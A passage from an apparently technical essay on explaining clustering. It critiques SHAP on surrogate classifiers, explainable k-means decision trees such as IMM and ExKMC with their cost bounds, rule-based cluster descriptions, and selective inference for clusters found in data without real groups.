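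Yu and Chiu tried three clustering algorithms with two to eight clusters and chose k-means with four. They named each cluster based on its most distinctive features. One was high in fat, meat and sodium (616 people), one in fibre, fruit and vegetables (449), one in free sugars, snacks and sugary drinks (469), and one in dairy, cereal and saturated fat (612). They judged four clusters more informative for dietitians than three, although three would have been slightly more stable and better separated.

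They then trained three classifiers to predict the cluster from the same 25 features, using 80% of the people for training and 20% for testing. XGBoost, one of the three, builds decision trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The macro-F1 score falls when a classifier misses members of a cluster or wrongly assigns people to it, and it gives every cluster equal weight.

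| Classifier | Held-out accuracy | Held-out macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96.3% | 0.963 |
| XGBoost | 92.1% | 0.920 |
| Random forest | 88.8% | 0.887 |

Yu and Chiu applied SHAP to the logistic regression, the most accurate of the three. Total sugars had the largest average effect overall, followed by folate, iron, free sugars and fibre. For the fruit and vegetable cluster, the top features were folate, iron, fibre, fruit and vegetables. For the meat cluster, the top feature was total sugars, which its members eat relatively little of. These rankings use absolute SHAP values, so they don't show whether high or low intake puts someone in the cluster. A dietitian who saw only the ranking might assume that people in the meat cluster eat a lot of sugar and advise them to cut down.

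Yu and Chiu acknowledge that predicting cluster labels from the features that produced them can look circular. They treat the accuracy as a check on the surrogate and "not as evidence of clinical or external predictive validity", and they do not claim that the SHAP values reveal causes.

They describe the accuracy as evidence that the clusters are reproducible, which is true only in a narrow sense. They clustered all 2,146 adults before setting any aside, so the test participants had already influenced the labels. A better check is to recompute the centroids from resampled participants. When they did this, the new clusters matched the old ones with an adjusted Rand index of 68%. Clustering on the nutrients alone gave an index of 44%, and clustering on the food groups alone gave 24%. The classifier can predict the labels accurately even if a different sample or choice of features would have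 produced different labels.

### Why logistic regression did best

Yu and Chiu take the success of logistic regression as a sign that roughly linear combinations of features separate the clusters. But this is true of any k-means clustering. The nearest centroid is the one that maximises

$$s_c(x)=2\mu_c^\top x-\|\mu_c\|^2,$$

because the remaining term in the squared distance, $\|x\|^2$, is the same for every cluster. Logistic regression with four classes also computes one linear score per class and picks the largest. It can therefore reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, whatever the data look like. Decision trees split on one feature at a time and have to approximate a slanted boundary with many small steps, which probably explains their lower scores.

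The formula also roughly predicts the SHAP results. With standardised features and the average person as the reference, the SHAP value of feature $i$ for cluster $c$ is its weight times its value, $2\mu_{ic}x_i$. Standardised features have similar average absolute values, so the feature ranking for a cluster should mostly follow the absolute values of its centroid's coordinates.

For each cluster, Yu and Chiu list four features on which it is high and four on which it is low, and 17 of the 20 top SHAP features appear in these lists. They regard the fit between the SHAP results and the cluster names as support for the clusters. However, they had chosen the names from the same feature profiles, so a good fit was to be expected.

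SHAP adds more when explaining individual assignments. For one participant in the sugary cluster, free sugars, sugary drinks and total sugars contributed most, which could help a dietitian decide where to start. But for k-means, LRP provides individual attributions without a surrogate. The surrogate here, a logistic regression, disagreed with k-means on about 16 of the 430 test participants, and for them SHAP would explain membership of a cluster k-means hadn't put them in.

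### The recipe and what TreeSHAP computes

The procedure is much the same for any clustering:

1. Run the clustering and store each point's cluster.
2. For each cluster, label its members 1 and all other points 0. This is the one-versus-rest form. The alternative is a single classifier with one output per cluster.
3. Train a classifier on part of the data and measure its label fidelity on the rest.
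4. Compute SHAP values for the classifier's output, usually a probability or its log-odds.
5. To describe a whole cluster, average the absolute SHAP values over its members.

Many analysts use tree-based classifiers because TreeSHAP is fast. To find the output when only some features are known, TreeSHAP works down from the top of the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch the point would take. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights their outputs by the share of training points in each.

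Suppose the clusters in the earlier example, with centroids at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 6), are compact and equally large. A one-versus-rest tree for the first cluster can test whether $x_1<2$ and then whether $x_2<3$, and return 1 if both are true. The lines $x_1=2$ and $x_2=3$ are exactly the k-means boundaries of that cluster, so the tree gives the same membership as k-means at every point, including points far from the data.

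For the point (1, 1), the tree's expected output is 1/3 if neither feature is known, 1/2 if only the first is known, 2/3 if only the second is known, and 1 if both are. The Shapley values are therefore 1/4 for the first feature and 5/12 for the second. A tree that tests the second feature first gives the same output as this one at every point, but the two Shapley values swap. The attributions from this version of TreeSHAP therefore depend on the tree's layout as well as its output. Another version replaces unknown features with values from a set of reference points. With the training data as the reference, it gives 1/3 to each feature for both trees.

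LRP gave the first feature 7.05 and the second 0.95 at the same point, mainly because the cluster at (4, 0) is the closest alternative. The tree can't reflect this because its output is 1 everywhere inside the cluster. A random forest or logistic regression produces a graded output, but that output measures the classifier's confidence, which doesn't have to follow the distances that k-means compares. So even a surrogate that matches the cluster boundaries perfectly can lead to a different explanation.

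### Identical labels, different reasons

In practice, the classifier rarely reproduces the cluster boundaries exactly away from the data. The earlier tree, for example, matched every k-means label but ignored one of two linked features. A simpler case allows an exact comparison of the attributions. Suppose a table contains the same measurement twice, so feature 2 always equals feature 1, and k-means finds centroids at (0, 0) and (4, 4). The point (1, 1) has squared distances of 2 and 18 to them, so its score is the difference, 16. The midpoint between the centroids is (2, 2) and both weights are −8, so the exact k-means attribution is (1 − 2) × (−8) = 8 for each feature.

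A tree with a single split at $x_1=2$ assigns every point its cluster label. If the clusters are equally large, TreeSHAP gives feature 1 a value of 1/2 and feature 2 a value of zero. A tree that splits on feature 2 instead is just as accurate, but the two values swap. A random forest would typically credit both features, because it considers a random subset of features at each split and so uses each about half the time.

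Matching the graded score as well as the labels does not solve the problem. Consider surrogates of the form $a x_1+b x_2+32$. Since the two features are equal in all the data, any surrogate with $a+b=-16$ gives exactly the k-means score at every data point. With the midpoint as the reference, the attributions at (1, 1) are:

| Weights $a$ and $b$ | Score at (1, 1) | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 |
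|---|---|---|---|
| −8 and −8 (k-means) | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| −16 and 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| −24 and 8 | 16 | 24 | −8 |

More data of the same kind would not help to choose among these, so the result depends on the training procedure. A common procedure penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when the two weights are equal. Here that happens to give the k-means answer. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights would be the same for the first two rows.

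Exact copies of a feature are easy to find and remove, but partial overlap is common. In the dietary data, free sugars are part of total sugars, and both contribute to the percentage of energy from carbohydrates. The more closely two features vary together, the harder it is to tell from the cluster labels which one the clustering used.

Comparing the models on shuffled data can expose the difference. Suppose the points are spread evenly along the line from (−2, −2) to (6, 6). Shuffling the values of feature 1 among the points creates combinations that never occurred, such as (1, 5). The tree with the single split agrees with k-means on only 75% of the shuffled points, compared with 100% of the original points. This test takes little compute and uses the kind of altered points that SHAP relies on. However, it requires a clustering that can label new points, in which case a surrogate may not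 be necessary.

### Clusterings with no rule for new points

A surrogate is easier to justify for algorithms that only group the points they receive. DBSCAN, for example, looks for dense regions. The user chooses a radius and a minimum number of neighbours, and a point with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, together with their other neighbours, and the remaining points are noise. Adding a point can turn its neighbours into core points and join two clusters, so rerunning DBSCAN to find where a new point belongs may change the existing clusters.

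Agglomerative hierarchical clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Like spectral clustering, it doesn't produce a formula for assigning new points to clusters. Fragkathoulas and colleagues give this as their reason for using a surrogate in GALACTIC, their method for explaining clusters of time series. The surrogate is a neural network that outputs a probability for each cluster. To find the important parts of a series, they shuffle one time segment at a time among the members of a cluster and measure how much the surrogate's accuracy changes. They then look for small changes to the important segments that would move a series to another cluster.

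In their experiments, the surrogate often fell short of the near-perfect agreement they ask for. Its accuracy across 30 datasets ranged from 47.8% to 100%, with at least 95% on 13 datasets and less than 80% on eight. The lowest accuracy was on a dataset with only two groups, where guessing would do about as well. The groups were the datasets' known class labels, not the output of a clustering algorithm, so the accuracies reflect how hard the classes are to predict more than how well a network can copy a clustering.

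The explanations can have a high success rate despite these failures. On a dataset of worm movements, the surrogate was 62.2% accurate, yet GALACTIC found a change that moved the series to another cluster in 98.5% of the cases tested. Fragkathoulas and colleagues tested only series that the surrogate had classified correctly, and they used the surrogate's predictions to judge whether a series had moved. A high success rate therefore shows that the search works on the surrogate, but the altered series might still belong to its original cluster.

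### Does a surrogate built like k-means help?

Kauffmann and colleagues recommend their kernel k-means network as the surrogate for DBSCAN, spectral clustering and hierarchical clustering. They note that these algorithms, like the network, typically rely on distances between individual points. An analyst can keep the network's structure and adjust its parameters, such as the weights of the support vectors, until its boundaries match the clusters, and then explain the network with LRP. The same approach works for clusters that experts have corrected by hand.

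They argue that this surrogate is less likely to add or hide a Clever Hans effect, but they give no experimental comparison with a generic classifier. The example with the duplicated feature provides a simple test of this claim.

Suppose feature 1 is tumour size and feature 2 is a scanner setting that rose with tumour size in every image. A clustering based on ordinary distances uses both. A tree that splits only on size would hide the scanner's influence, and one that splits only on the scanner setting would make the clustering look worthless. The warning about generic classifiers is justified in this case.

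The kernel k-means surrogate does better if its support vectors stay at data points, because each support vector then has two equal coordinates. The first-layer weights are proportional to the differences between support vectors, so the weights for the two features are also equal. LRP therefore gives both features the same credit at every data point, however the fitting procedure weights the support vectors.

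The protection disappears if the procedure can also move the support vectors. Support vectors at (0, 2) and (4, 2) reproduce all the labels, but the boundary between them depends only on feature 1, so feature 1 receives all the attribution. The protection therefore comes from keeping the support vectors on the data, not from the structure of the network.

The surrogate also has to use the same distance as the original algorithm. If DBSCAN had used tumour size alone, a surrogate that measures distance with both features would still fit every label, but it would assign half the attribution to the scanner. It would then add a Clever Hans effect, which it was supposed to prevent. So the argument holds when the analyst knows how the original algorithm compares points, but it offers little protection if the algorithm is a black box.

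DBSCAN poses a further problem because it labels some points as noise, while kernel k-means assigns every point to a cluster. Noise points may lie on all sides of the clusters, so treating them as one more cluster would be awkward. It seems more natural to label a point as noise when its distance to the nearest cluster exceeds a threshold.

### Applying SHAP to an approximate assignment rule

Some clustering algorithms already have a rule for assigning new points, so they do not need a trained surrogate. The standard Python implementation of HDBSCAN, a successor to DBSCAN that can find clusters of different densities, includes an approximate prediction function. This function keeps the clusters fixed and assigns a new point based on its closest neighbour, using a distance adjusted for density. It labels points too far from any cluster as noise. KernelSHAP can query this function directly.

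Using HDBSCAN's prediction function avoids training a classifier, and the predictions follow the density structure that HDBSCAN found. But they are approximate, because running HDBSCAN again with the new point included might give a different answer. The function's basic output is also just a label, which has to be coded as 1 or 0, although the software can compute graded memberships.

SHAP combines feature values from different points, and many of these combinations fall in empty regions, where HDBSCAN is likely to label them noise. With the duplicated feature, replacing only one of the two values moves the point off the line that contains all the data. If the new point is labeled noise, it has left its cluster without joining another. The attribution then partly explains why the original point is in a dense region, as well as why it belongs to one cluster instead of another.

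### Shuffling features and reassigning the points

In *Algorithm-Agnostic Interpretations for Clustering*, Scholbeck, Funk and Casalicchio (2022) also query the clustering itself, but they use permutation instead of Shapley values. They shuffle one feature's values among all the points, reassign the points to the existing clusters, and measure how much the assignments change. An earlier method measured only the share of points that switched clusters. Scholbeck and colleagues allow other measures, including separate ones for each cluster.

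Scholbeck and colleagues show why this matters with two simulations using c-means, a version of k-means with graded memberships. In the first, one of four clusters was three times as large as each of the others. Shuffling either of the two features left 58% of the points in their original clusters, so the features seemed equally important. Yet the first feature was the main one defining three of the four clusters. When they gave each cluster equal weight, the similarity between the old and new assignments was 0.43 after shuffling the first feature and 0.64 after shuffling the second, so the first feature appeared more important.

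The second simulation had three clusters. The overall similarities were again close, at 0.62 and 0.66, but the results for individual clusters were very different:

| Shuffled feature | Similarity, cluster 1 | Similarity, cluster 2 | Similarity, cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Feature 2 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.26 |

Cluster 1 depends only on the first feature, and cluster 3 depends mostly on the second. An overall ranking hides this difference because it averages over the clusters. An overall SHAP ranking, like the one that put total sugars first in the dietary study, can hide such differences too.

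Permutation handles the duplicated feature reasonably well. With the evenly spread data from before, shuffling either feature moves 25% of the points to the other k-means cluster, and shuffling both together moves 50%. In the tree with the single split, shuffling feature 1 moves 50% of the points and shuffling feature 2 moves none. But permutation understates the importance of features with many near-copies. If the table contained ten copies of the measurement, shuffling one would move fewer than 3% of the points, and each column would look almost irrelevant. Shapley values would still add up to the whole effect. Scholbeck and colleagues deal with near-copies by shuffling related features as a group.

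The test on real data used 30 measurements of cell nuclei from 569 breast tissue samples. The algorithm had not seen the diagnoses, but its two clusters matched them in 92% of cases. Clustering again with only the four most important features matched the diagnoses in 89% of cases, compared with 52% for the four least important. The ranking therefore clearly separated informative features from uninformative ones. The test is weaker evidence that the ranking reflects how the original clustering used the features, because many of the 30 measurements overlap and a different set of four might have done as well.

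Scholbeck and colleagues acknowledge that reassigning points may not give the same result as rerunning the algorithm on the altered data. They call their approach algorithm-agnostic, but it still needs a way to assign points to clusters. For hierarchical clustering, they suggest choosing the cluster with the smallest linkage value, the distance used to decide which clusters to merge. This rule may not reproduce the original labels, because hierarchical clustering never undoes a merge and a point can end up closer to another cluster than to its own. The rule therefore needs the same label fidelity check as a trained surrogate.

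### Finding features is easier than finding patterns

A surrogate may be useful even if it doesn't reproduce the algorithm's reasons, because many users mainly want to know how the members of a cluster differ from the rest of the data. *Beyond Feature Importance* tests this with 120 artificial datasets of 500 points and 10 to 100 features. Each dataset represents one cluster, in which 80% of the points follow a planted pattern in two to four features. For example, those features might all be high or be correlated with one another. The test uses no clustering algorithm, so it measures how well a method describes a group, not how well it explains why points were assigned to that group.

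The study compares a random forest surrogate with permutation importance, principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and LIME. LIME explains a classifier's prediction for one point by fitting a simple model to its predictions at nearby points. Averaged over the 12 types of pattern, the forest ranked 96% of the planted features at the top, compared with 76% for principal component analysis. The forest also stayed accurate as the number of irrelevant features grew, while principal component analysis got worse. LIME's highest-ranked rules consistently included important pattern features.

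These results support using surrogates to find relevant features, but they also show two weaknesses. First, the forest's importance scores were often only slightly higher for planted features than for irrelevant ones. For a pattern with two high and two low features, the weakest planted feature scored only 0.001 above the strongest irrelevant one on average, so a user who did not know the pattern could not tell which features belonged to it. Second, an importance score does not show how features act together. Three features that are high in the same people could receive similar scores to three that are high in different people, although the clusters are very different. *Beyond Feature Importance* uses permutation importance for the forest, but averaged SHAP values share this weakness. The paper concludes that none of the methods reliably recovers all the patterns.

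### How much surrogates disagree

The most direct comparison of SHAP results from different surrogates is in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025), where the surrogates copy a simulation instead of a clustering. The simulation is a version of Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, in which agents on a grid move away if too many of their neighbours are of a different type. Five inputs, including population density and the agents' intolerance, determine whether the agents settle and how segregated they become.

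The team trained 16 kinds of surrogate on the results of 50 input settings, each simulated five times, and tested them on 150 others. They then compared how the surrogates ranked the five inputs by SHAP value. The surrogates fell into two groups, with similar rankings within each group. In a random forest, intolerance was the main influence on whether the agents settle and density was the main influence on segregation, whereas in a nearest-neighbour model most of the inputs had substantial importance. Saves and colleagues conclude that their SHAP results mostly describe the surrogates, not the simulation.

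But the surrogates also differed in accuracy. For whether the agents settle, the predictions of the six models in one group had correlations of 0.77 to 0.87 with the true outcomes, while those of the ten in the other group had correlations of 0.21 to 0.82. Pairs of surrogates with similar predictions tended to have similar SHAP values. Much of the disagreement between their SHAP values may therefore come from poor models, which an accuracy test would have ruled out. The experiment does not show that equally accurate surrogates give very different explanations.

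It was also a favourable case for surrogates because Saves and colleagues chose the input settings themselves and varied the five inputs independently. The training data therefore included unusual combinations, such as low density with high intolerance, and a surrogate that relies on the wrong input will usually mispredict some of them. Someone clustering survey answers or medical records can only use the combinations that occur in the data. If two features nearly always move together, surrogates can agree on almost every label and still divide the attribution between those features very differently.

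Saves and colleagues recommend comparing the explanations of several accurate surrogates of different types, reasoning that these are unlikely to share the same artefacts. This is sensible for clusters too, and features whose credit varies widely between surrogates deserve particular caution. Agreement between surrogates is less conclusive. In the example with the duplicated feature, a random forest and a logistic regression with squared penalties would both divide the credit about equally even if the clustering had used only one of the two features, because the labels would be identical either way.

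## A small decision tree that replaces k-means, with a proved limit on the loss

A classifier trained on cluster labels keeps the original clusters and may misrepresent how the algorithm formed them. Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, avoid this problem by building a small decision tree whose leaves become the new clusters. Each split compares one feature with one threshold, and a tree for $k$ clusters has exactly $k$ leaves, so a point's path through the tree fully explains its assignment. The new clusters are usually less compact than those of k-means, but the paper proves a limit on how much worse they can be.

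### Building the tree

The cost of a k-means clustering is the total squared distance between the points and the centroids of their clusters. K-medians, a close relative, adds up absolute differences instead and uses medians as centres. The tree-building algorithm, Iterative Mistake Minimization (IMM), is nearly the same for both:

1. Run k-means and keep the centroids.
2. List every split of the form $x_i\le\theta$ that leaves at least one centroid on each side.
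3. For each split, count the mistakes, which are the points it separates from their own centroid. Choose the split with the fewest.
4. Set the mistaken points aside and repeat on each side until every part contains a single centroid.

The finished tree assigns every point to the leaf it reaches, including the points set aside during construction. Take eight points that k-means divides into three clusters at a total cost of 10:

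| Cluster | Points | Centroid | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 4 |
| B | (2, 4), (3, 3), (4, 2) | (3, 3) | 4 |
| C | (10, 1), (10, 3) | (10, 2) | 2 |

The split $x_1\le 7$ separates C from the other two clusters without a mistake, so IMM chooses it first. No single threshold separates A from B perfectly, so IMM then chooses $x_1\le 2$, which makes only one mistake: it puts B's point (2, 4) on A's side. The k-means cost is now 11.5 for A's leaf, which holds four points, 1 for B's leaf, which holds two, and still 2 for C, for a total of 14.5.

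Standard decision-tree algorithms can also fit the k-means labels, but they don't choose splits by counting mistakes, and Dasgupta and colleagues show that they can produce clusters with arbitrarily high cost. In a simplified version of their example, 500 points lie at (−2, 0), 500 at (2, 0), and one each at (−2, 100) and (2, 100). K-means with three clusters groups the two distant points together, at a total cost of 8. ID3, a standard algorithm, first separates the two large groups because this sorts the labels best, but the same split also separates the distant points from each other. With only three leaves, one distant point must then share a leaf with 500 points 100 units away. The cost rises to about 9,980, although the tree's label fidelity is 99.9%. IMM first splits on the second feature, which separates the distant points from the rest without a mistake, and its tree matches k-means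 exactly.

### The price of explainability

The price of explainability is the cost of the tree's clustering divided by the lowest possible cost for the same number of clusters:

$$\text{price}=\frac{\text{cost}(T)}{\text{cost}(\text{best clustering})}.$$

In the eight-point example, the price is 14.5 / 10 = 1.45, the lowest possible for a tree with three leaves. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that, for any dataset, the k-means cost of an IMM tree with $H$ levels of splits is at most $8Hk+2$ times that of the clustering it started from. For k-medians, the factor is $2H+1$. The example has two levels and three clusters, so the k-means guarantee is a factor of 50, far above the actual 1.45.

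Later work narrowed the range considerably. In the table, $O(k)$ means at most a constant times $k$, and $\Omega(k)$ means at least a constant times $k$.

| | k-medians | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound for two clusters (2020) | 2 | 4 |
| Upper bound for $k$ clusters (2020) | $O(k)$ | $O(k^2)$ |
| Lower bound for $k$ clusters (2020) | $\Omega(\log k)$ | $\Omega(\log k)$ |
| Best known upper bound | $1+H_{k-1}$ | $O(k\ln\ln k)$ |
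| Best known lower bound | about $\ln k$ | $\Omega(k)$ |

Here $H_{k-1}$ is the sum $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{k-1}$, which grows like $\ln k$. For ten clusters, the k-medians bound is 3.83. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) proved the best upper bounds for both k-medians and k-means in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*. Their k-medians bound applies to the average cost of an algorithm that repeatedly picks a random cut from those that separate at least two centres. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proved the same factor for a method without randomness, provided that either the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed. For k-means, a small gap remains between the upper and lower bounds, and Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the best possible bound is proportional to $k$.

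The original proof shows why k-means does so much worse than k-medians. Suppose 11 centroids lie at 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 10 along one feature, and every possible cut makes at least $t$ mistakes. Then for each of the ten gaps between neighbouring centroids, at least $t$ points have half of the gap or more between them and their own centroid. Along this feature, the original clustering therefore has a loss of at least $10\times t\times\tfrac12=5t$ under k-medians and $10\times t\times\tfrac14=2.5t$ under k-means. A cut can leave its $t$ mistaken points with a centroid up to 10 units from their own, which adds up to about $10t$ under k-medians and $100t$ under k-means. The added loss is 2 times the original under k-medians and 40 times under k-means. With 21 centroids, the ratios would be 2 and 80. The k-means ratio is larger because squaring shrinks the many small deviations in the original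 clustering and magnifies the few long moves caused by the cut.

These losses can recur at every level of the tree, and separating $k$ clusters takes at least $\log_2 k$ levels. Dasgupta and colleagues built a dataset where the losses are unavoidable. The centres are random corners of a high-dimensional cube, and each cluster contains one point per feature, displaced from its centre in that feature alone. Any cut on a feature then separates one point from its centre in every cluster that the cut reaches. The centres are all far apart, so each separated point adds a large loss.

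IMM usually does better on real data than its worst-case bound. In *ExKMC*, Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian (2020) found that its sum of squared distances was typically within 5–30% of that of standard k-means. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) helps to explain this by studying data drawn from a mixture of distributions instead of the worst possible dataset. A point makes the tree's sum larger than that of the unrestricted clustering only if it lies further from its centre than the threshold does. The paper's bound on the probability of this falls exponentially as the threshold moves away from the centre, so the two sums should be nearly equal when clusters are well separated.

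An analyst can also calculate the loss for the data at hand, at least relative to the k-means clustering that the tree started from. That ratio seems more useful in practice than a worst-case factor of 50. Finding the best tree is harder. Gupta and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can always find a tree whose loss is within a factor of about $\tfrac12\ln k$ of the best tree's, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

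### A small loss does not identify the right features

The bound limits only the loss in cost, so a tree can satisfy it while ignoring features that k-means uses. In the eight-point example, k-means uses both features equally to separate A from B. At the point (1, 1), the exact attribution against cluster B is 4 for each feature. The tree separates A from B using the first feature alone, but a split on the second would also have made one mistake and led to the same cost of 14.5. In the earlier example with the duplicated feature, a tree that ignores one copy can even have a price of 1.

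A small increase in loss from replacing k-means with a tree isn't evidence that the data contains real groups. If points are spread evenly over a square, k-means with four clusters can split the square into quarters, and a tree with cuts through the middle reproduces those quarters with no added loss.

The path also doesn't show how the thresholds were chosen, a process the tree doesn't simplify. A point is in A's leaf because its first feature is at most 2, but the choice of 2 depends on centroids that k-means calculated from both features of all the points.

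### Replacing the old clusters or describing them

Whether the explanation is exact depends on which clusters the analyst keeps. If the tree's clusters replace the k-means clusters, the full and correct reason that the point (2, 4) belongs to A is that its first feature is at most 2. The same rule assigns any new point. If the analyst keeps the k-means clusters and only uses the tree to describe them, this explanation is false, since k-means puts (2, 4) in B. The tree is then a surrogate with a label fidelity of 7 out of 8 and has the same weaknesses as other surrogates.

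*SpEx* (2025) classes the original method as intrinsic explainability because the tree replaces the reference clustering. This works well for a new customer segmentation, for example, where nobody depends on the k-means clusters yet. It is less suitable for explaining decisions already made with k-means.

An exact explanation can still be long. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example with one point at the origin and $k-1$ others, each with the value 1 in its own feature and 0 elsewhere. A tree needs all $k-1$ features to give every point its own cluster. With 20 clusters, the longest path has 19 conditions.

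### What extra leaves buy

ExKMC, a method by Frost and colleagues, starts with an IMM tree and adds leaves, so a cluster can have several leaves. It keeps the original centroids fixed and labels each leaf with the centroid that has the lowest total squared distance to the leaf's points. At each step, it makes the split that most reduces the sum of these totals over all leaves. This sum never rises, and with enough leaves the tree reproduces the k-means clusters exactly.

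In the eight-point example, one extra leaf brings the k-means objective back to 10. Splitting A's leaf at $x_2\le 3$ isolates (2, 4), which ExKMC then labels as B. But cluster B now has two descriptions. A point belongs to B if its first feature is above 2 and at most 7, or if its first feature is at most 2 and its second is above 3.

Frost and colleagues tested the method on ten real and two artificial datasets. On 11 of the 12, two to four leaves per cluster brought the cost within 1–2% of standard k-means. The exception was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and they suspect that single pixels describe an image too poorly. In an example with four clusters of newsgroup messages, the basic tree used three words and the expanded one used seven. A standard decision tree sometimes matched the k-means labels more closely than ExKMC but had a higher cost, as in the example with the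 two distant points.

Makarychev and Shan (2021), in *Explainable k-means. Don’t be greedy, plant bigger trees!*, prove that allowing slightly more than $k$ clusters, for instance 110 instead of 100, lowers the worst-case factor from roughly $k$ to roughly $\log^2 k$. The factor compares the tree's cost with that of the best clustering into $k$ clusters. Their extra leaves count as extra clusters, whereas ExKMC adds leaves but keeps the number of clusters at $k$.

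*SpEx* notes that a tree large enough to match k-means exactly has no price of explainability but is arguably less explainable. The price measures only how much the tree increases the k-means cost, so the length of its explanations has to be judged separately.

### Rules for clusters from any algorithm

IMM needs centroids to build a tree. The method in *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (Ofek, 2024) needs only the data and the cluster labels. It describes each cluster with a short rule, such as an age between 16 and 35 and an education level between 4 and 13. In an example with census data, this rule covered 92% of one cluster (its coverage), and 4% of the people who matched it belonged to other clusters (its separation error). The method also evaluates each rule's conciseness, which is 1 divided by the number of conditions.

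Cluster-Explorer first divides each numerical feature into ranges in several different ways. It then looks for combinations of conditions that most members of a cluster share, using frequent itemset mining, a technique also used to find products that shoppers often buy together. Finally, it discards rules that match too many points outside the cluster and keeps those that no other rule beats on all three criteria.

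Ofek compared the methods on 98 clusterings of 19 datasets, produced by five algorithms. The overall score is the average of coverage, conciseness and 1 minus the separation error. Cluster-Explorer scored 0.84. SkopeRules, which extracts rules from a random forest, scored 0.72, a decision tree scored 0.58 and SHAP scored 0.32.

The comparison favours Cluster-Explorer because the score consists of the criteria Cluster-Explorer was designed to meet. The score also strongly favours short rules. A rule with one condition, 75% coverage and a 25% error scores 0.83, while the two-condition census rule scores 0.79. SHAP doesn't produce rules, so Ofek converted its values into rules by averaging them over ranges of each feature. SHAP's low score shows that this conversion works badly, not that the SHAP values are unfaithful to the classifier.

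A small user study provides some independent support. Twelve people with a background in computer science rated explanations from 1 to 7 without knowing which method had produced them. Cluster-Explorer averaged 5.92, SkopeRules 3.71 and the decision tree 3.42. However, the participants saw each rule's coverage and error, which probably influenced their ratings.

These rules describe the points in a cluster but don't reproduce the clustering. Some points in a cluster match none of its rules and some points outside it match one, whereas a tree gives every point exactly one path. The rules also have no equivalent of the tree's limit on the loss, because they leave the clusters unchanged.

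### Trees for clusters that express uncertainty

*Explainable Evidential Clustering* (Lopes de Souza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2025) extends IMM to algorithms that can leave a point's cluster partly undecided. Evidential clustering gives each point a total weight of 1, divided among sets of clusters. A point halfway between clusters 1 and 2 might have most of its weight on the set {1, 2}, meaning it belongs to one of the two but the data don't show which. The tree has one leaf for each set, so with two clusters it has leaves for "1", "2" and "1 or 2".

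Mistakes now differ in severity. If a point belongs to cluster 1, the answer "2" is wrong, but "1 or 2" is only vague. The user sets how much vagueness to tolerate with a parameter $\lambda$. The answer "1 or 2" earns no credit at $\lambda=0$, half credit at $\lambda=1$ and full credit as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. Negative values tolerate answers that are too specific. With $\lambda=0$ and ordinary clusters, the algorithm is identical to IMM.

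In the best result that Lopes de Souza and colleagues report, the explanation was satisfactory 93% of the time, on an artificial dataset with two clusters. An answer counts as satisfactory if it includes the correct one. By this standard, answering "1 or 2" for every point would score 100%, although the algorithm can't do this because it has to give each set its own leaf. When only exact matches count, the same tree scores 65%, and the best tree for that dataset scores 75%. On two of the real datasets, the best exact-match scores were 59% and 65%. The tree explains the original clustering without replacing it, so the explanation is at least partly wrong for every mismatched point.

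## Clustering data that contain no groups

The methods described so far all take the clusters as given. If the data contain only one group, even an accurate explanation describes a division that the algorithm created. Statisticians have studied this problem closely because biologists routinely cluster cells and then test which genes differ between the clusters.

### One bell curve cut in half

Suppose that 100 values of a single feature come from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. K-means with two clusters cuts them at about 0. The upper half of the bell curve has an average of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-2/\pi}\approx 0.60$, and the lower half mirrors it. An ordinary t-test divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error:

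$$t=\frac{0.80-(-0.80)}{0.60\sqrt{1/50+1/50}}\approx 13.$$

Analysts usually treat a $t$ above about 2 as significant. If someone had fixed the two groups in advance, a $t$ of 13 would occur by chance less than once in $10^{20}$ trials. But k-means put the high values in one cluster and the low values in the other, so a large difference was certain. More data makes the result look even stronger, and with 400 values $t$ is about 26.

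If we add a second, independent feature with half the spread, k-means still splits the data along the first feature, because that reduces the squared distances most. A classifier trained on the two labels is nearly perfect, and SHAP attributes its predictions almost entirely to the first feature. The exact k-means attribution also gives the second feature a weight of zero, because the centroids lie at about (0.80, 0) and (−0.80, 0). Both explanations are faithful to the model, but a reader could easily conclude that the first feature separates two types of customer, when it is only the feature that varies most.

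Testing the classifier on held-out points, as in the dietary study, does not reveal the problem, because their labels come from the same arbitrary cut at 0. A classifier trained on 80 of the 100 points learns almost exactly where the cut is and, on average, labels more than 99% of the other 20 correctly. Its accuracy shows that the cut is easy to learn. Clustering only the training points and assigning each test point to the nearest centroid doesn't help either, because this divides the test points at nearly the same place.

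Holding out data does not fix the significance test, for the same reason. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated 2,000 datasets that each contained a single group. They clustered part of each dataset, assigned the remaining points to the clusters with a nearest-neighbour classifier, and ran an ordinary test on those points. The test still produced far too many false positives. In the bell-curve example, splitting 100 new values at 0 would again give two groups with averages of about −0.80 and 0.80.

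### A p-value that accounts for the clustering

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. Gao and colleagues calculate this probability only over datasets in which the algorithm returns the same two clusters. Accounting for the fact that a hypothesis was chosen using the same data that tests it is called selective inference.

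To make the calculation feasible, they keep the shape of each cluster fixed and slide the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centres. Let $d$ be the observed distance between the centres and $S$ the set of distances at which the algorithm still returns the same clusters. The p-value is

$$p=P(D\ge d \mid D\in S),$$

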